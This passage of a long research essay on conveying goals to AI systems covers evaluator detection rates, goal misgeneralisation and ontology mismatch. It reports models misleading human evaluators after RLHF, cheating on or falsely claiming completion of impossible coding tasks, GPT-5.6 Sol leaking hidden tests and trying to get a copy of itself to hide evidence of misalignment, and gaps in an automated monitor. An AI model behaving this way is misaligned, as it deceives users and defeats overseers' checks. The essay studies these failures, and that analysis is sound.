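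These experiments are strong evidence that language models can hold relevant knowledge that their answers leave out, and researchers can now compare methods on models with known secrets. The original difficulty remains, because these comparisons rely on secrets that somebody can check. If a system had worked out that the dementia compound would fail in year thirty, nobody could check a probe's reading against the right answer until then.

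*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training a language model with a range of evaluators, from those who see little to those who see more, and telling it which kind it is facing. Once the model is in use, developers would tell it to answer as though an ideal evaluator were judging it, in the hope that it will use what it knows to work out what such an evaluator would approve.

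Unlike ratings from a single evaluator, training of this kind gives the model evidence that better evaluators catch more. But the model could draw either of two lessons that fit every evaluator in the training data. It might learn that an ideal evaluator would see everything that happened. Or it might learn that an ideal evaluator is somewhat more careful than the best one in training, and go on hiding whatever that ideal evaluator would still miss.

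## How often is failed work accepted or reported as success?

To measure how often people accept failed work, a researcher has to know which work failed without the people judging it knowing. One way is to set tasks with known answers and hide the answers from the judges.

### An experiment with a hidden answer key

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on ratings). One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithm puzzles. Other people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answers to the questions, and the puzzles came with an average of 34 tests each.

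The evaluators had much less time. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged the work each model produced on 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version they were judging.

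When Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model using a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar answers, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6.0 percentage points. It rose by 9.4 points when the reward model had instead learned from the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programs, the share approved rose by 14.3 points after training. The share of work that was correct barely rose in any of the three cases.

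| Task and source of the reward | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Share of wrong work that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

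The last column covers only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Evaluators with a 58.5% error rate did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The students tried at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. But incorrect programs, which typically failed a student's first test before training, could pass all of the student's tests afterwards. The later programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on tests. On the questions, the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its error. The later model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

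When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct work instead, the models were correct more often and, when they were wrong, misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result is weaker evidence about ratings than it first appears, because the reward didn't use human ratings. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, after noticing in a pilot study that evaluators wrote about that many simple tests themselves. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), so it is a reasonable approximation of a hurried evaluator's judgment. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or the evaluators' skill.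 The percentages would probably be different if evaluators had an hour per program. The direction of the change is more useful, and it appeared with all three rewards.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

A researcher can also give a model a task that has no honest solution. Nobody then needs to check the work, because any claim of success is false.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

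These figures measure different things. Anthropic counted attempts to get around the tests, which might include rewriting a test so that it passes whatever the code does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the other figure, from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo counted false claims that the task was complete. A model that rewrites the tests and tells the user would add only to Anthropic's count, while one that leaves the tests alone but falsely says it has finished would add only to Apollo's. The figures therefore can't show which model is more honest. Neither figure measures how often people accept failed work, because nobody had to decide whether to use it.

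On Apollo's task, GPT-5.4 lied in 7% of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10%, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5, the newest of the three models. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on any of Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so the 29% rate looks specific to this situation. Apollo found that in 22.1% of samples GPT-5.5's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. It may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

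Instructions also affect how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on an Anthropic report, reports that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems by default and on 20.0% when instructed not to. Telling a system not to cheat evidently helps, but relying on such instructions would be unwise.

The number of false reports a user gets depends on how many of their tasks are impossible. Suppose a user gives 100 tasks to GPT-5.5, which completes the 90 that are possible and lies about 29% of the 10 that aren't. The user gets about 93 reports of success, of which 3 are false. If 90 of the tasks are impossible and it completes the other 10, the user gets about 36 reports of success, of which 26 are false. People who ask for things at the edge of what is possible, such as a drug that prevents dementia, often don't know which case they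 are in.

Rates that change this much between versions can't be carried over to later models. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi interpreted OpenAI's report on its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as showing "a lying problem". Both are overall judgements that can't be converted into a rate of false reports.

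### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol caused problems for a different kind of measurement. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a task AI models can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The result is a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours.

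METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

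The score depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three scores come from the same runs. A client who judged the model only by whether its work passed would think it could handle projects that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Under METR's usual method, the figure is about a day and a half of work.

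The highest estimate is also more than ten times as long as the longest tasks. To reach it, METR would have to assume that the pattern on tasks of up to a day holds for much longer ones, and it considers its tasks unreliable in that range. Discarding the cheating attempts is no better, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The correct figure under METR's own rules could be even lower than 11.3 hours, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success. But the model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly, in which case scoring them as failures understates its ability. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before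 publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### When the judges are experts

Tests that stay secret make it harder for a model to produce work that satisfies only the tests, but they still cover only what somebody thought to test. For instance, OpenAI measures whether its models can reproduce changes that engineers made to a large internal codebase, and counts an attempt as a success if it passes hidden tests. The engineers who maintain the code might still reject a passing change because it is hard to read or duplicates code elsewhere, so a pass rate is not an estimate of how much of the work experts would accept.

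There is often no adequate test for research, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked experts to grade it. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an AI agent could not look up the findings. The agent got each team's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to computing power and the web. It had to write its own paper, which members of the original team, who had spent months on the question, then graded as conference reviewers.

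The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in the machines they had rented. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal signals, and when these failed it concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

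The agents mostly did not report failure as success. They dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented data. Each agent could also send drafts to a copy of the model acting as a referee, and the referee never recommended acceptance. But when an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave this too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports. A client who read only those reports could have overestimated the quality of the work.

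The AI referee raised many of the objections that the human experts later did. It might be able to tell good research from bad, or it might reject everything. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because both papers were bad.

The rejections are convincing for these two papers, but two cases are too few to establish a rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, they had already chosen their own approach to the question, and some of them co-authored the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings.

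Ordinary peer review would give larger numbers but is worse at detecting failure. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Someone who wants to show that an AI system can do research could submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

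### Failures that nobody counts

In all of these studies, somebody was able to recognise the failures. For work that nobody can check, there is nothing to count. Suppose a system fails in a fraction f of its tasks, and its evaluators detect a fraction d of the failures. Leaving aside good work that they wrongly reject, they will record a failure rate of

f × d

A recorded failure rate of 5% could mean that the system fails 5% of the time and the evaluators catch every failure, or that it fails half the time and they catch one failure in ten. If the recorded rate falls after training, either the system has become better at the task or the evaluators have become worse at noticing its mistakes.

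The experiment by Wen and colleagues is an example of the second. After training, evaluators caught about 52% of the incorrect programs, down from about 70%. Without the answer key, the researchers would have seen only that the evaluators' rejection rate fell by 14.3 percentage points, and would reasonably have thought the model had improved.

d may be lower for the failures that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might build a test for whether a model is secretly scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer may not check for this because a human researcher would be unlikely to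 do it. They acknowledge that many errors by current systems are still fairly easy to catch.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would probably have noticed worse things too. The reported incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a test before release can't settle whether they have, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

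A low recorded failure rate can mean that little work failed or that evaluators missed the failures, so interpreting it requires a separate estimate of d, the share of bad work that evaluators catch. To estimate d, researchers can mix work they know to be bad with good work, hide which is which, and count how much of the bad work the evaluators catch. If the measured d is 0.5, a recorded failure rate of 5% suggests a true rate of about 10%.

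OpenAI similarly tested the automated monitor that looks for misbehaviour by its coding agents. People had labelled 21 internal transcripts as fairly serious, at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of its attempts. It rated 63 borderline transcripts 3 or higher 69% of the time.

Those transcripts only included misbehaviour that people had already found, so OpenAI also tried to estimate how the monitor would do on kinds nobody had thought of. It deleted the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a score of at least 2, but fewer than half reached 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review transcripts that score 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these cases. OpenAI says it is working on extra checks for unusual cases with lower scores.

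A detection rate measured on one set of failures may not hold for another. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, and a probe of the model's activations could identify the flawed programs almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues used it on their own models, which gave misleading answers although nobody had deliberately trained them to.

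The dementia company could make an answer key from drugs that people started taking more than thirty years ago and whose long-term effects are now known. It could show its evaluators only the first six months of results, with the drug names removed, and count how often they approved a drug that later failed. This would estimate how misleading early results can be. But the old drugs weren't chosen by a system trained to win the evaluators' approval. Such a system would tend to find compounds that the evaluators misjudge, so they could approve failures much more often than they did in this test.

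## What goes wrong when the learner does not share the specifier's concept?

A specifier can judge every example correctly and still convey the wrong goal, because any finite set of examples fits more than one concept. The learner may settle on a different concept from the specifier's, one that fits every example so far but may lead to a different judgment in the next case. If nobody can check that case, the disagreement can go unnoticed.

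### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue will expect an emerald dug up in 2051 to be blue.

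"Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" includes a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" the strange word. Goodman thought we are right to prefer "green" because we have a long record of successful predictions using it. That may be a good enough answer among people, who share much of this record, but a learner with a different record could prefer another word.

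Saul Kripke found a more radical problem in Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. He defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. A sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant "plus" and not "quus", so that 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. The person can't point to their past sums, because those fit both rules. If they say they meant counting two heaps together, the sceptic can ask the same question about "counting".

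Goodman's puzzle is about what a learner should infer from the examples, while Kripke's is about whether the specifier meant anything definite. Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, was that we say a person means plus when their answers agree with those of the people around them. Whether or not this answer works, the sceptic's argument applies equally to a request for checkmate, which is easy to verify, so it gives no special reason to doubt requests for results that nobody can check.

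David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural ones. Green would then be a better candidate for a word's meaning than grue, whichever language you started with. A specifier who relies on this needs the learner to favour natural properties too, and to treat the same ones as natural.

### The coin at the end of the level

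In a well-known experiment, a learner acquired the wrong concept. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles competently, so its skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

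The reward was correct throughout. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall beside the coin, but further experiments favoured "go right".

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was an error depends on whether the trainers wanted a line or something yellow, and their reward didn't distinguish between the two. Kripke's question is practical here because a specifier who has never seen a red line may not have decided whether it counts.

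A success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate doesn't show that it was ever looking for the coin. It ran straight past coins that it didn't happen to touch.

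Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

These older experiments used small networks trained on only one game. They show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it happens in current language models. Language models learn from human writing first, which should make them more likely to choose the concept a person had in mind.

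A more recent experiment shows that a language model can still describe a concept differently from the people who chose the examples. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small model an invented word using examples of deliberately wrong answers. When asked what the word meant, the model described incomplete or incoherent answers, "like a digital shrug". Carelessness is different from wrongness, but many examples show both. When the researchers replaced the invented word with the model's own longer description of it, the answers scored as even more wrong than the training examples, so the wrongness score couldn't show which of the two concepts the model had learned.

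The CoinRun remedy also requires someone to know which result is right when the two concepts lead to different results. The game's developers can see where the coin is, but the dementia company can't tell which promising compounds will fail.

### Caring about things you never observe

Coins are visible, but in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, you see a smile and infer that the person is happy. You can also care about the happiness of people you will never meet.

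He imagines an AI system that shows him snapshots of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. He probably won't notice it unless the system draws his attention to it, so he will rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. If he does notice mass graves, it will probably be because a snapshot shows a news broadcast about them, and he will rank that world low. The system may then learn that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

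The obvious correction is to aim for what the evaluator values rather than his estimate of it. In the work on partial observability, the evaluator and the learner describe what happened in the same terms, so this target is assumed to be well defined. Wentworth asks what would happen if their terms differed. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be content just to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, what should the system do?

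The learner could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results. But people can't work out all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their understanding of the world at all. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker who has to judge a proposal for genetic engineering.

If the system plans using the person's model of the world, it inherits that model's mistakes, but if it uses its own, better model, the things the person values may not appear there. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means.

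Wentworth thinks even a learner with a very different view of the world could share some of the specifier's concepts. Trees, for example, form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you a lot about the others. An alien could notice this too.

### Curing depression without the concept of depression

In January 2021, Abram Demski published a follow-up to Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* that separates several difficulties people had been conflating. A person may lack the time or ability to evaluate their options. Their choices may not reveal what they value. The learner may have a different ontology from the person's, meaning the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. And even for a system with a perfect model of what people value, changing those values may be easier than satisfying them. Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly describing the mismatch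 between ontologies.

Demski's example is depression. We talk about it as one hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on. Many psychologists think there is no such single cause, only a set of problems that reinforce each other. He imagines people who can't grasp this account but want to get rid of depression, and an AI system that understands all the linked problems but has no concept of depression. The system should be able to help better than they can, but it has nothing that corresponds to their goal. It shouldn't just convince them that depression is cured, and if it adopts their cruder model, it will be worse at treating them.

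Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that a system should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He would rather start from what the people believe. They can believe that the system's estimate of how depressed someone is is more accurate than their own, just as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The system's estimate should then match the true level of depression, as they understand it. If it had to match their estimate instead, the system could succeed by fooling them.

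This solves part of the problem, because people can rely on a concept they don't fully grasp, as Putnam relied on botanists for "elm". But people still need good reasons to trust the system. A patient can judge a psychiatrist by qualifications and by how earlier patients fared, but a system that makes thirty-year predictions has no comparable record yet.

Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which pleasing the ghosts of your ancestors is your main reason for being honest and hard-working, and for not murdering your relatives. You then learn that there are no ghosts. You could keep all your other values and drop the ghost explanation, drop every value you had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which of them you would have held anyway. A system might correctly predict which you would do, but you might not trust your own reaction to such a shock. You would want help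 thinking it through rather than a perfect prediction of your reaction.

### Diamonds after a change in physics

The learner can also lose a concept it once had. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses a system whose goal is to make diamonds. Its programmers write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the system's model of the world, in which atoms are the basic objects. The system then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains no basic objects called carbon atoms, so the tool finds none.

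The system doesn't necessarily stop. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 99.9% and the old physics 0.1%. If the new physics is right, every plan appears to produce no diamonds. A plan that would produce n diamonds under the old physics therefore has an expected value of

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × n = 0.001n

The system chooses the plan with the highest n, so all its decisions depend on a theory to which it assigns a very low probability. Its predictions could still be excellent, because accurate prediction doesn't require it to track what counts as a diamond.

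Researchers call this the ontology identification problem. De Blanc (2011) introduced it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and proposed a way for a system to translate its goal. He considered defining the goal entirely in terms of the system's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, but rejected this because people care about what happens in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for that.

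De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of states. If U assigns a value to each state of the old model and φ maps states of the new model to states of the old one, then the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The difficulty is choosing φ. He looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If you translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, you should end up with nearly the same prediction as if you had used the new model directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

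He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

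The result is less clear if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. Under the same map, the second position in the new corridor has a value of 1 and the third about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal justifies giving the third position half credit. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. A search for the best available map also always returns one, however bad it is, which is the fault Demski worried about.

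Sometimes a goal can't be translated because it depends on a pattern that doesn't exist. In Wentworth's example, a farmer wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. This makes sense because hens form an order. If one hen pecks a second and the second pecks a third, the first usually pecks the third too. If hens often pecked each other in circles, no hen could be third. The farmer could then try to make his hens form an order, or he could go back to his reason for wanting the hen to be third.

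Wentworth thinks this happens less often than people fear. Circles don't matter if they are rare. A better theory usually keeps the old patterns, because it has to agree with the old theory wherever that theory predicted correctly. For example, a gas still has a temperature when physicists describe it molecule by molecule. If doctors replace "dementia" with a dozen separate diseases, the company can probably still say which patients it was worried about. If not, it can go back to the reason for its request, which was that people should keep their memory and independence.

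### When two models must share a concept

People manage to share concepts despite the problem Goodman raised. A child who hears "green" a few times does not take it to mean "grue". Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer from how few examples babies need that babies must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. They also point out that researchers find structures in neural networks that seem to match human concepts, and that different networks often represent things in similar ways. Concepts seem to be normally shared, at least to a large extent, but this evidence does not guarantee that they will be in any particular case.

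They prove a theorem about when there is a guarantee. Alice and Bob each have a model of the world. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things they can both observe, such as two long series of rolls of the same loaded die. Alice's model explains what the two series have in common by a latent variable, Λ. Bob's model may use a completely different one. The theorem has three conditions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
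- Each person's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once you know its value, seeing one series tells you nothing more about the other.
- You can work out the value of Alice's latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable is "natural" if it accounts for the connection between the two parts and you can work it out from either part alone. The die's bias is approximately natural, because a long series of rolls is enough to estimate it, and once you know it, past rolls don't help you predict future ones. If Alice's latent variable is natural, the value of Bob's latent variable determines the value of hers, whatever Bob's variable is.

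This is because Bob's latent variable must reflect everything the two series have in common, or it wouldn't account for the whole connection between them. You can work out Alice's variable from either series, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain that information.

The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. Alice can therefore be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines her variable. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. If Alice knows nothing more about Bob's model, only a natural latent variable gives her this guarantee.

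If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same again. The two batches usually agree, unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

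This is encouraging for the word "dementia". A patient's hospital tests and her family's account of her daily life may each be enough to show whether she has it, at least in clear cases. If dementia also explains most of what the tests and the account have in common, it is roughly a natural latent variable. The company and its learner need to agree only about how such evidence is related, even if they disagree completely about which compounds work.

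The guarantee has several limits. Many parts of the world share no natural latent variable, and Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the interesting ones to be approximate. The theorem also doesn't show which word refers to which variable. It proves that a translation exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Similarly, the product of two 1000-digit primes determines the primes, but someone who has only the product can't find them in practice.

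### Understanding a goal and being directed by it

Language models now offer a more direct argument that concepts are shared, since you can ask them questions in ordinary words. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) began a long dispute about how much this matters. Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had once told a story in which your mother is in a burning building and you ask a genie to get her further from its centre. The genie throws her out. Yudkowsky's point was that even a simple wish depends on a great many values that the person making it doesn't mention.

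Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, mostly did what people meant, not what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers about which outcomes are good. He distinguished a system that understands human values, but might lie or stay silent about them, from a function that people can consult about any outcome. He thought GPT-4 was becoming such a function, with about the judgement of an average person. He concluded that MIRI's researchers had overestimated how hard it would be to create one. He did not claim that they had expected AI systems to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

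Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the genie story was about getting a complicated goal into a system's preferences, and that having the same information in its predictions isn't enough. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which a working machine might need but which were never the main obstacle. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

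Other commenters debated how much a consultable function would help. One pointed out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would help much. Others replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. Another argued that a better model of the world makes every concept easier to specify, including the wrong ones. It therefore helps only if the right goal becomes easier to specify relative to the wrong ones. A learner that understands people well has the concept of a good result, but also that of a result people will approve of.

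One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any itself. Nobody in the discussion could measure this. Later behaviour somewhat supports Yudkowsky's distinction. For example, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes cheated on impossible coding problems even when told not to. A model that capable presumably knows roughly what "cheating" means, although it may have considered some of its tricks legitimate.

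Barnett seems right that specifiers no longer need to spell out everything they value, which is an advance on the genie. But his standard was the judgement of an average person, who can't tell which compound will prevent dementia. The function would also evaluate outcomes from descriptions, which, like snapshots, can leave out a genocide.

### Teaching concepts in both directions

Some researchers have tried to find out what concepts a person is using instead of assuming that the learner already shares them. This matters when a learner infers goals from behaviour, because people act on how they see their situation as well as on what they want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude they want to be hit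 by a bicycle.

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew the building was unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

A better observer considers her beliefs and preferences together. Say he starts with four equally likely possibilities: she prefers the bakery or the restaurant, and she does or doesn't know about unlocked buildings. Her walk to the restaurant rules out only the possibility that she prefers the bakery and knows about unlocked buildings. She prefers the bakery in one of the remaining three, so the chance of that is now one in three. If he later sees her choose a bakery that is open to the street over a restaurant, he can conclude that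 she prefers bakeries and didn't know about unlocked buildings.

Rane and colleagues tested this on simple mazes with hidden shortcuts. In the hardest case, the simulated walker didn't know that shortcuts existed, and in two of the three mazes it couldn't reach its preferred goal without one. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences was confidently wrong about them, while one that also inferred what the walker knew got them right. Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70% inferred the right preference in this case, compared with 98% or 99% in the others. This suggests that people usually allow for what someone else doesn't know.

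The researchers had told the program in advance which concepts the walker might lack. They say this hard-coding would clearly be insufficient in real settings. Even a learner that can infer both things needs evidence that separates them. Demski mentions Stuart Armstrong's result that behaviour alone can't separate them in general. Someone who always picks apples over pears may like apples, or may like pears and choose as badly as possible. Armstrong showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove the problem.

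People can also learn concepts from a machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activations for patterns associated with plans, and kept those that carried information absent from human games and could be taught to another AI system. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board.

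All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples of its play than before. Schut and colleagues never had to put the concepts into words, because the players could generalise from the positions. This is good evidence that people can learn some machine concepts. It doesn't show how many they can learn, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable and taught them to some of the best players in the world. In chess, AlphaZero's wins also give people independent evidence that its ideas are good. But the dementia company could learn a system's concept of a promising compound and still not know whether the concept was any good.

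Hewitt and colleagues studied invented words that can carry concepts in either direction between people and models. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and adjusted only that word's numbers until requests using the word produced answers like a set of examples. They then asked the model to explain the word, replaced the word with that explanation or a synonym, and measured whether this changed the answers in the same way as the new word had.

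The table gives some of their results. A score of 0% means that the model answered as it normally does, and 100% means that its answers matched the training examples.

| Concept in the examples | New word | Model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
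| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's description was usually a good guide to what the word did. But it largely failed to capture the habit of saying "like", which the word itself reliably produced, so someone who read only the description would have misunderstood the word's effect.

In an informal test, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its invented word for one-sentence answers, and one suggestion was "lack". When they then asked it for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the invented word, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "a lack answer" means a short one. Two models can therefore share a concept that people don't, although these two come from the same company and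 may have learned it from similar data.

A specifier could use such words to convey a concept that has no name. But Hewitt and colleagues chose concepts they could already recognise, asked a strong language model to write the examples, and measured success by counting words or asking another model to judge. A new word trained on compounds that the dementia company had approved would be as ambiguous as the approvals.

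## Does writing the goal in a formal language remove the problem?

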